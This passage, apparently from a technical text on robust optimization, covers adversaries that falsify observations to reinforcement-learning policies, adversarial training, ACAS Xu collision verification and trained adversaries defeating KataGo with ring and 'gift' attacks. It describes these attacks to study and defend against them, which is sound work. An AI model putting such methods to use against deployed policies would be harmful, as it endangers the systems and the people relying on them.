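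Smoothness gives no such protection in a robust MDP, where the reports are accurate and the policy may have to react strongly to them. Suppose two shops each normally sell 100 units a day and receive their orders overnight. The first orders 100 units every evening regardless of its stock, and the second orders enough to start each day with 120. If the stock counter reads 30 too high, the first shop is unaffected, while the second starts each day with 90 units and ends it with 10 customers waiting. If the counter is accurate but demand rises to 110 a day, the second shop never runs short. The first falls 10 units further behind every day, and if it began with no spare stock, 300 customers are waiting after a month.

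### The adversary's own decision problem

Once the designer has fixed a policy π that uses no memory, the adversary who falsifies its observations faces an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is the report, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the policy becomes part of the environment. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

When decisions follow one another, a perturbed input can reduce later rewards as well as the immediate one, because the action taken affects which state comes next. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π from state s satisfies V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over actions a and next states s′. Here B(s) is the set of inputs the adversary can substitute for s, P gives the transition probabilities, R is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The policy's action depends on the perturbed input ŝ,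 while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s and the action.

Grand-Clément's theorem therefore applies to the adversary. With finitely many states, a worst adversary exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. For systems too large to solve exactly, reinforcement learning can search for this adversary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained neural networks as adversaries. Each network receives the true state and proposes a change to each sensor reading, which the program cuts down to the allowed size. The policy then acts on the altered readings, and the adversary learns from the negative of the policy's reward. The method needs to run the policy but not to compute its gradients. The table shows average total rewards over 50 runs for policies that control four simulated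 robots.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

Random noise is a poor test of robustness. It reduced the Ant policy's reward by only 7%, while the learned adversary made the robot walk backwards. The fourth column shows an attack that alters the readings to change the policy's action as much as possible at each step. It did much less damage than the learned adversary, which takes later consequences into account. In the scheduler DeepRM, too, how much an attack changed the actions did not match how much harm it did.

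A learned adversary may still miss the worst case. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, attacked standard policies for the same four robots with two kinds of adversary trained by reinforcement learning. On Hopper, the policy's reward was 79 against the first kind and 823 against the second. The second kind did more damage on Ant, where the rewards were −1,398 and −3,107 respectively, so a tester should try several adversaries.

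The weakness can also occur without neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps. An adversary that shifted the reported position by one square repeatedly sent this policy into a trap. They then computed a policy with memory against that particular adversary, which almost eliminated the damage. But the adversary stayed fixed in this test, and a new one could be designed to target the new policy.

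### Is there a best policy?

No memoryless policy in the three-state example is best from every starting state when the adversary can respond to any policy. The table gives the worst-case totals, assuming the adversary can report any state.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
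| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A memoryless policy can guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it stays regardless of what it observes, but that policy earns nothing from state 1. The coin flip also does better from state 1 than any deterministic memoryless policy. Zhang and colleagues used this example to prove that a memoryless policy that is best from every state does not always exist, and that randomising can help.

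Memory helps if the starting state is known. From state 1, the policy can ignore all reports, move once, and then stay forever, earning a total of 100. From state 3, the same plan takes it to state 1, where it stays and earns nothing.

In September 2026, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues proved in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that no amount of memory solves this problem. A policy that was best from every starting state would need a worst-case total of 100 from states 2 and 3, like the policy that always stays, and at least 50 from state 1, like the coin flip. To earn anything from state 1 when the reports are honest, it must at some point have a chance of moving, say after n reports of "state 1". An adversary can produce the same n reports when the true state is 3, and the policy would then have the same chance of moving out of state 3 and losing a reward.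 Its worst-case total from state 3 is therefore below 100, so no policy can be best from every starting state.

A best policy exists if the designer knows the probability of each starting state and the policy can use memory and randomness. The min-max and max-min values are then equal, as in von Neumann's theorem. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute approximate solutions by splitting each step in two, so that the adversary first picks a report and the policy then picks an action. Their solver tightens lower and upper bounds on the value of the game until the gap between them is within a chosen tolerance.

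Giving memory to both the policy and the adversary can favour either one. In a game with two decisions, it reduced the policy's value from 0.25 to 0 because the adversary could adapt its report to the policy's first action. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, it raised the value from about 0.76 to 0.82 (compared with 0.86 without an adversary) because memory helped the policy detect false reports. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the start of Freeway uncertain to get this result. From the standard start, the best policy was a fixed list of moves that did not depend on the screen, so no false report could affect it.

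The calculations grow quickly with the number of decisions. A random game ten steps deep had 3.1 million states and took 37 minutes to solve, and every two extra steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30. The Freeway game covered 12 decisions but took only two seconds, because many of its situations were equivalent.

Li and colleagues work with a restricted model in which no allowed false report can change which action is best. A best robust policy therefore always exists, and it is the same as the ordinary best policy. They suggest that most practical tasks meet this condition. Stock control usually doesn't, because a shop that restocks to a fixed level needs a different order for every stock count.

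### A factory and its distribution centre

The supply-chain example by Dai and colleagues turns the min-max problem into a sequential one. On day t, a factory makes xₜ units, up to its capacity Kₜ, and ships yₜ units to a distribution centre. Its stock F changes by

Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ + xₜ − yₜ, with 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ Kₜ and 0 ≤ yₜ ≤ Fₜ + xₜ.

A shipment sent on day u takes Lᵤ days. The arrivals aₜ are therefore all the shipments for which u + Lᵤ = t. With demand Dₜ, the centre's net stock N changes by

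Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + aₜ − Dₜ.

When N is positive, the centre holds I = N units. When N is negative, it has a backlog of B = −N. The policy π sets production and shipments using everything observed so far, and the adversary picks a distribution over whole sequences of demands, delivery times and capacities. The problem is

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of E[Σ (c xₜ + h₁Fₜ₊₁ + h₂Iₜ₊₁ + k Bₜ₊₁)],

where c is the cost of making a unit, h₁ and h₂ are storage costs, and k is the cost of a unit of backlog. Dai and colleagues add a limit on stockouts:

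max over P in 𝒫 of Pr(Bₜ₊₁ > 0) ≤ 1 − α, for every day t.

Suppose α is 0.95, so the chance of a backlog on any day must not exceed 5%. Demand is 100 units a day, the factory ships 100 a day, and trucks normally arrive the next day. The centre normally ends the day with 50 units to spare. A late truck takes three days, which causes a backlog of 50 on two evenings. If 2% of trucks are late, independently of one another, the centre has a backlog on 4.0% of days. If the ambiguity set allows 3% to be late, this rises to 5.9%, which exceeds the limit. With 100 spare units and 3% of trucks late, only two late trucks in a row cause a backlog, which happens on 0.09% of days. Even if late trucks always come in pairs, there is a backlog on only 1.5% of days.

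Reacting to a late truck can leave the centre with excess stock. Suppose the centre keeps 50 spare units, and the factory ships 200 units on the day the truck fails to arrive. The backlog clears one evening sooner, but once the late truck arrives, the centre holds 150 spare units instead of 50. A policy that tracks shipments still on the road can take the late truck into account. Dai and colleagues warn that locally sensible reactions to delays can make a whole supply chain unstable.

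The stockout limit applies to each day separately. If backlogs on different days were independent, a 5% daily chance would mean a 64% chance of at least one backlog in 20 days. The limit also doesn't account for the size of a backlog. Dai and colleagues offer an alternative that limits the average backlog in the worst few percent of cases.

The problem may be hard to solve because an ambiguity set around whole sequences generally links what can happen on different days. Such a set need not be rectangular, so the designer cannot count on a day-by-day Bellman equation.

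### Collision avoidance in closed loop

Most research on verifying neural networks checks one decision at a time. A popular test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. The original design was a huge table of rules. The developers compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of five previous commands and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

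A typical single-decision property is that the system orders a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks command in the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to verify the closed loop, which includes both.

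They first changed the system by rounding the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the networks receive them. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same command, so a computer can check the cell by running the network once. The search works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation.
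2. For each set and each possible last command, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard the states in which they would have given a different command.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search works back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first becomes active, it has found a complete route to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the route with the original networks. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

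The assumed conditions are much easier than those a real system would face. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys every command exactly and at once. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

Even so, the search found collisions in the original system, usually in under a minute. In one, the intruder came into range at high speed, and the system ordered a turn immediately, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more troubling case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system caused a collision by turning it back.

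A third collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before impact, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

They then proved that the rounded system avoids every collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The system's full range of own speeds starts at 100 feet per second, so the proof covers less than a fifth of it. The search found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below the proved range.

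The proof applies to the rounded system, so an operator relying on the proof would have to install the rounding step too. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

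Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. The simulations show that collisions are rare under these assumptions, which the search cannot show, but they could not have established where the safe range begins.

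Other closed-loop proofs from the period covered less. One was for a simplified system related to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft, and took 227 processor-hours. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute. Other teams verified the 45 networks only for small sets of starting positions.

The 2026 work by Kaplowitz and colleagues drops the assumption of perfect sensors and bounds what a policy can achieve when an adversary falsifies its observations. The Freeway game in that work lasts 12 decisions, whereas the 159-second collision involved a new command every second.

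## Can a rule be trained to withstand the worst case?

A designer solving the min-max problem must choose the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, but each change to the rule can move the worst case to a different input. If the loss and the uncertainty set are simple enough, the designer can use algebra to eliminate the maximization over inputs, which leaves an ordinary minimization problem. For neural networks and other complicated rules, designers instead search for inputs that cause high loss, train the rule on them, and repeat the search as the rule changes.

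### Removing the adversary by algebra

Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg. It takes w₁ small crates, which weigh 10 kg give or take 1, and w₂ large crates, which weigh 20 kg give or take 5. The load must stay legal for every pair of weights in this box. Since more weight is always worse, the designer can check the heaviest case alone:

11w₁ + 25w₂ ≤ 1,000.

One condition has replaced infinitely many. In general, suppose a constraint Σ aᵢwᵢ ≤ c has coefficients aᵢ that can lie up to rᵢ from their nominal values āᵢ. It holds over the whole box exactly when

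Σ āᵢwᵢ + Σ rᵢ|wᵢ| ≤ c.

The absolute value is needed because some wᵢ may be negative, for instance when a trader sells. The adversary then lowers aᵢ instead of raising it. Operations researchers call the new condition the robust counterpart, and an ordinary linear solver can handle it.

When the worst point is less obvious, linear programming duality does the same job. Take the warehouse that supplies ten shops, each with an error of up to 40, where the budget set lets the errors add up to at most three full-sized ones. The adversary chooses fractions uᵢ between 0 and 1, with a sum of at most 3, to maximise Σ 40uᵢ. Now pick any numbers z and pᵢ, none negative, with z + pᵢ ≥ 40 for every shop. Then

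Σ 40uᵢ ≤ Σ (z + pᵢ)uᵢ ≤ 3z + Σ pᵢ,

so the right-hand side is a valid ceiling on the total error. Setting z = 0 and every pᵢ = 40 gives 400, which is far too high. Setting z = 40 and every pᵢ = 0 gives 120, the true worst case. Duality guarantees that the lowest ceiling is always exact for linear problems like this one.

The adversary's maximum has become a minimum, which the designer can merge with the choice of margin b. The whole problem is to minimise the worst cost t subject to

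t ≥ b + 3z + Σ pᵢ, t ≥ 4(3z + Σ pᵢ − b), and z + pᵢ ≥ 40 for every i.

A solver returns a margin of 72 and a worst-case cost of 192 in a single run, without searching for bad inputs. The method requires the loss to be a simple function of the disturbance, such as a linear one. A neural network's output is usually not that simple, and duality then gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that may be loose. Designers can still train against a loose bound, as Giraud and colleagues did with their penalty on certified violations.

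### Training on the adversary's examples

Adversarial training replaces the exact calculation with a double loop like that of Sinha and colleagues. The inner loop holds the rule fixed and searches around each record for the allowed input with the highest loss. The outer loop holds those inputs fixed and adjusts the rule's parameters θ slightly to reduce the loss on them.

Holding the inputs fixed looks like a mistake, because changing the rule would normally move the worst input too. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows why it is correct. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of C(θ, x) over x in U. If U is closed and bounded, C and its slope in θ are continuous, and a single input x* attains the maximum, then

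∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ C(θ, x*).

The movement of x* drops out because x* is already the adversary's best choice, so a slight move away from it gains the adversary nothing to first order.

In the shop, where errors lie between −40 and +40, the worst error at a margin of 20 is +40. The cost at that error is 160 − 4b, which has a slope of −4, so the loop raises the margin b. At a margin of 30, the worst error is −40 and the slope is +1, so the loop lowers the margin. At 24, the two errors cost the same. By Danskin's theorem, the worst-case cost then changes in each direction at the higher of the two errors' rates of increase. It rises by 1 per unit as the margin goes up and by 4 per unit as the margin goes down, so 24 is the minimum. A program that had found only the +40 error would raise the margin above 24 and increase the worst-case cost.

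Networks built from ReLU units violate the smoothness condition at their corners. Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify adversarial training of image classifiers. They argued that the violation matters little because the corners make up a vanishingly small share of all points.

A poor search in the inner loop is a much bigger problem. Suppose the shop trains its margin with a gradient search that always starts from an error of 0. At a margin of 20, this search stops at −40 and misses the worse error of +40. The reported slope is +1, so the loop keeps lowering the margin until it is close to 0. By then the reported worst cost has fallen from 60 to 40, while the true worst cost has doubled from 80 to 160.

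The training record shows steady improvement, but the loop has arrived at a rule whose worst case the search misses. Testing the finished rule with the same search would therefore repeat the false result. Adding a second starting point at +40 would fix the problem in the shop example, but nobody knows where to put the extra starting points for a network with hundreds of inputs.

### Chasing the adversary in circles

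Many methods save time by updating the rule and the adversary together, without finishing the search at each step. Suppose a company has two shops and shifts x units of spare stock from the southern one to the northern one, while the adversary shifts y units of demand to the south. Let the extra loss be xy. The solution is to leave both at zero. With a step length η, simultaneous updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

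The company moves stock towards the surge, the adversary moves the surge away, and their choices circle the solution. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², so the choices spiral outward. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

The extragradient method fixes the problem in this example by looking one step ahead. Each side first works out where both would land, then takes its real step using the slopes at that point. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1, so the pair spirals inwards. The method has general guarantees when the loss is bowl-shaped for the designer and dome-shaped for the adversary.

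Without those shapes, no comparable guarantee is likely. In 2020 Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that finding an approximate local solution, where neither side can gain much by a small move, is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast method. They also proved that methods using only loss values and slopes can need exponentially many evaluations, whereas the corresponding task in ordinary minimisation needs only a moderate number. Their proof covers problems in which one side's choice can restrict the other's, which isn't the case in most training, so it applies more to the general problem than to any particular rule.

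### Penalties or learned adversaries?

Researchers have mainly tried two defences for policies that receive false observations. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false reading can cause (D in Zhang and colleagues' bound). The second alternates between training an adversary against the current policy and training the policy under that adversary's attacks.

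A penalty treats every change of action alike, regardless of its later consequences. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate this limitation with a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge is better in fog, but a policy learns this only if its training accounts for what happens several steps after a misreading. Training against a learned adversary makes the policy account for these delayed effects.

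Nakanishi and colleagues compared the defences on four simulated robots, using two standard learning algorithms. PPO learns only from fresh experience, while SAC also reuses stored experience. The table shows each policy's average reward under the most damaging of their attacks.

| Robot | PPO, penalty | PPO, learned adversary | SAC, penalty | SAC, learned adversary | SAC, virtual adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
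| HalfCheetah | 2,839 | 3,504 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 1,528 | 1,806 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d | 281 | 2,359 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 3,196 | 2,408 | 68 | −354 | 2,757 |

The learned adversary did better than the penalty on three robots with PPO but on only one with SAC. The comparison is hard to interpret because most of the policies trained against an adversary also used the penalty, and the PPO versions were trained for twice as many steps.

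The last column shows the better of the two versions of Nakanishi and colleagues' own method for each robot. The method uses the policy's existing estimates of each action's future reward to work out which false readings would do most harm, so it doesn't need to train a separate adversary. It also softens the adversary, so that it favours harmful readings without always choosing the worst one. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training has trouble reaching the balance point between two learners, and that softening makes this point easier to find. This explanation fits the circling in the two-shop example, but they did not test it separately.

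Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained each defence separately for the same 2 million steps. They tested two kinds of learned adversary, one that chooses false readings directly and one that first chooses which action to provoke. Their own method, Advis, reuses and reweights ordinary training runs. If an attack would halve the probability of an action the policy took, Advis halves the run's weight, and it multiplies the factors for successive actions. Runs that remain likely under attack therefore count most in the estimate of worst-case reward.

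| Robot | Penalty | Adversary chooses readings | Adversary chooses actions | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 343 | 1,934 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 869 | 615 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 222 | 1,624 | 2,155 |

Here the penalty beat both learned adversaries on two of the three robots. But the methods trained for the same number of steps, so alternating training may not have finished. Across the two studies, neither of the older defences is reliably better, and the learning algorithm and amount of training matter at least as much as the choice of defence.

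The testing in this study is more informative than the ranking. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, compared with the 30 to 200 typically used in earlier work. For one type of attacker, they compared the settings that produced the strongest 5% against each of six defences and found little overlap. A tester who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses its settings on another will therefore tend to overestimate the second defence's robustness. They also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's final settings, so even these scores may somewhat overstate robustness.

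In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same three researchers combined the sensitivity penalty with other training terms. One of these, WocaR-RL, steers the policy towards actions with a high estimated worst-case value. Under the worst attack on Walker2d, WocaR-RL scored 185 alone and 4,444 with the penalty added. The researchers also let the program adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it whenever the estimated loss from attacks exceeded a set share of the ordinary reward. This raised the score for the penalty alone from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d but lowered it slightly on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074.

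The paper also corrects the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this raises the limit on the damage from 19,802 × D to 20,000 × D, so the bound remains just as weak in practice.

### Attacks that leave the task achievable

Strong attacks can make training useless. If an adversary blinds a robot halfway across a narrow bridge, no policy can get it across, and the robot learns nothing from falling every time. Weak attacks avoid this problem, but the robot learns little from them on open ground, where it could recover from much stronger ones.

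Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose adjusting the strength to the situation. For each state and action, let Q be the best achievable future reward without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable under the worst allowed attack. An attack is permitted if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst).

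Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6, the adversary must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. It may use any attack in its set when α = 0, but it cannot reduce the value when α = 1.

The limit still lets the policy learn to avoid danger. Suppose a detour is worth 90 normally and 50 under the worst attack, and the adversary uses its full allowance. At α = 0.6, the detour is worth 74 and the bridge 68, so the policy takes the detour. At α = 0.8, the detour is worth 82 and the bridge 84, so the policy goes back to the bridge. By choosing α, the designer sets how much ordinary reward the policy will give up for safety.

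These values are unknown for a large problem, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the future reward at each attack strength and pick the greatest strength that meets the limit. The prediction uses a slightly outdated copy of the policy rather than the best possible one. They tested the method on HalfCheetah by training an already trained policy for another 30 million steps. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths protected policies across a wider range of strengths, and the new method with α = 0.6 did better still, both without an attack and at every attack strength in the main comparison.

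The experiment used one robot and three training runs per setting. Its main test attack was the same gradient method used in training, so it is unknown whether the policies would withstand a learned adversary. The idea itself is also flawed in that training limits the perturbations in the situations where a failure does the most damage, while a real sensor failure won't be milder because the robot is on a bridge. The limit is a reasonable way to keep the policy learning, provided that the final test uses the full uncertainty set.

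### Does protection last? The evidence from Go

Experiments on the board game Go give the clearest answer so far. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture groups of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". With a few thousand visits per move, it is far stronger than any human.

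In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network but not see its weights, and it made only legal moves. This first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The second adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it.

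This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Human experts learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several leading programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go should be a favourable case for the defender because the program is already superhuman, the attacker has few legal moves, and a novice can learn to spot the attack.

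KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting at most a few tenths of a percent of practice games from positions typical of the attack. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a May 2023 version of KataGo beat the old adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against a defended version, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

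Another adversary started from an early stage of training, before it had learned the ring trick. It learned a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones to set up capturing one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture.

The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, a new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to attack that version. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A last adversary, trained against that version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had seen none of the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

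For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program was still vulnerable, which suggests that the patches were not why KataGo misjudged large rings. After some retraining, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

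The table collects the results. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
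| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search usually helped. But apart from the gift attack, all the successful adversaries used versions of the same ring trick, which differed in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. A person who understands the danger can handle all these versions about equally easily. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training but stayed vulnerable to slightly different ones, which suggests that it had not learned the general idea that a ring can be captured.

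Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays against copies of itself never has to deal with a weakness they all share. They suggest training against a far larger variety of attacks, which requires ways to produce attacks with less computing. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

A later result is more hopeful, but the test was weaker because it included no new adversary trained against the improved network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games played by the old adversary, the attack succeeded 23.9% of the time against this network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. KataGo's practice positions had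 also stopped the old adversary, but that protection failed once the adversary was retrained.

### When the disturbance does not adapt

Disturbances such as weather and sensor wear don't adapt to a policy. For these, the Go results are partly encouraging, because defending against a fixed attack required few resources and worked well. A warehouse policy trained on realistic delays may cope with similar delays for years. A rule that faces fraudsters, competitors or traders is vulnerable in the same way as KataGo, because these opponents do adapt, and the risk is greater if they can obtain a copy to practise on.

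The ring attacks are a reason for caution even without an adaptive opponent. Small variations that a person would consider irrelevant defeated the protection, and variations also occur naturally. A random disturbance is much less likely than a trained adversary to hit a gap in that protection, but a policy that makes thousands of decisions a day has many chances to meet one. Unlike Go programs, many operational rules have few enough inputs, or a simple enough physical model, for an exact robust counterpart or a proof over the whole set of perturbations.

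Where neither is feasible, a designer can freeze the finished rule and train fresh adversaries against it. These should start from several points, because an adversary that gets stuck in training makes the rule look safe. In the nine rounds of Go training, three adversaries did poorly against the versions they were meant to beat, but the last adversary in the series beat all three versions. This test is practical for small simulated systems. The full set of 2,328 attackers took Andam and colleagues about 1,382 processor-hours per policy, or 14 hours on 100 processors.

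## What does protection against the worst case cost in ordinary conditions?

The price of robustness is the average performance that a designer gives up by using the min-max rule instead of the best average-case rule. If θ₀ is the best average-case rule and θ_U is the min-max rule for the uncertainty set U, the price is

E[C(θ_U, x)] − E[C(θ₀, x)], with x drawn from P₀.

Under P₀, a robust rule never has a lower average loss than θ₀, because θ₀ minimizes average loss there by definition. But P₀ is only an estimate, so a robust rule can still have a lower average loss on new data.

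### How the price grows with the set

The table shows the shop's min-max margin for ranges of different sizes. The price is the mean cost minus 20, where 20 is the lowest mean cost that any margin gives on the recorded errors of −20, 0 and +20.

| Errors allowed for | Margin | Worst cost in that range | Mean cost on the records | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| ±20 | 12 | 32 | 25.3 | 5.3 |
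| ±33.3 | 20 | 53.3 | 20 | 0 |
| ±40 | 24 | 64 | 24 | 4 |
| ±60 | 36 | 96 | 36 | 16 |
| ±80 | 48 | 128 | 48 | 28 |

A shop that allows for forecast errors of up to 40 pays less on ordinary days than one that trusts the forecast completely. Beyond ±33.3, each further unit of allowed error adds 0.6 to the mean cost.

The designer can also fix the range at ±40 and compare margins by their mean and worst costs. Any margin below 20 or above 24 has a higher mean cost and a higher worst cost than some margin in between. From 20 to 24, each extra unit of margin raises the mean cost by 1 and lowers the worst cost by 4. These margins form the frontier, where one cost can fall only if the other rises.

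*The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 article on the budget set, popularized the term. In one of its examples, a knapsack problem, a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could be off by up to 10%. With no protection, the best load was worth 5,592. Protection against every weight being at its maximum reduced this by 5.5%, to 5,283. A budget that let about 37 of the weights reach their maximum reduced it by only 1.5%, to 5,506, with at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the limit.

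The 0.57% figure assumes that the weights vary independently. If damp weather makes every crate heavier at once, a budget of 37 is too small, and the planner has to accept the full 5.5% loss.

The loss in ordinary performance can also stop growing as the budget increases. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems, raising the budget beyond a certain point doesn't change the solution. For example, if every possible plan uses exactly five suppliers, a budget above five has the same effect as a budget of five, because the adversary gains nothing by raising the price of a supplier the company doesn't use.

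*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) reports results for controllers of simple linear systems, averaged over ten random cases. In two dimensions, one robust controller lowered the worst tested cost by 0.080 and raised the ordinary cost by 0.008. In five dimensions, a more cautious setting lowered the worst tested cost by 0.227 and raised the ordinary cost by 0.090, which is about four times as much increase per unit of reduction.

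### What learned policies give up

For policies that act repeatedly, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a limit on how much robust optimization can raise worst-case reward or lower ordinary reward. Let σ be the size of the adversary's set and H₀ a constant that depends on the task. At least one policy that is optimal in ordinary conditions has a worst-case reward per step within σH₀ of the best ordinary reward, so a designer who can tolerate a loss of σH₀ doesn't need robust optimization. The best robust policy does at least as well in the worst case, and its ordinary reward is no lower than its worst-case reward, so it gives up at most σH₀ in ordinary conditions.

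However, training does not always find the best robust policy, and the loss of reward in ordinary conditions can be much larger in practice. Li and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots, once to maximize ordinary reward and once to maximize reward under the strongest adversary. In the table, "attacked" means the lowest average reward under six kinds of attack. The last column gives the share of runs that would have to be attacked this way for worst-case training to yield more reward on average.

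| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Worst-case training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Worst-case training, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

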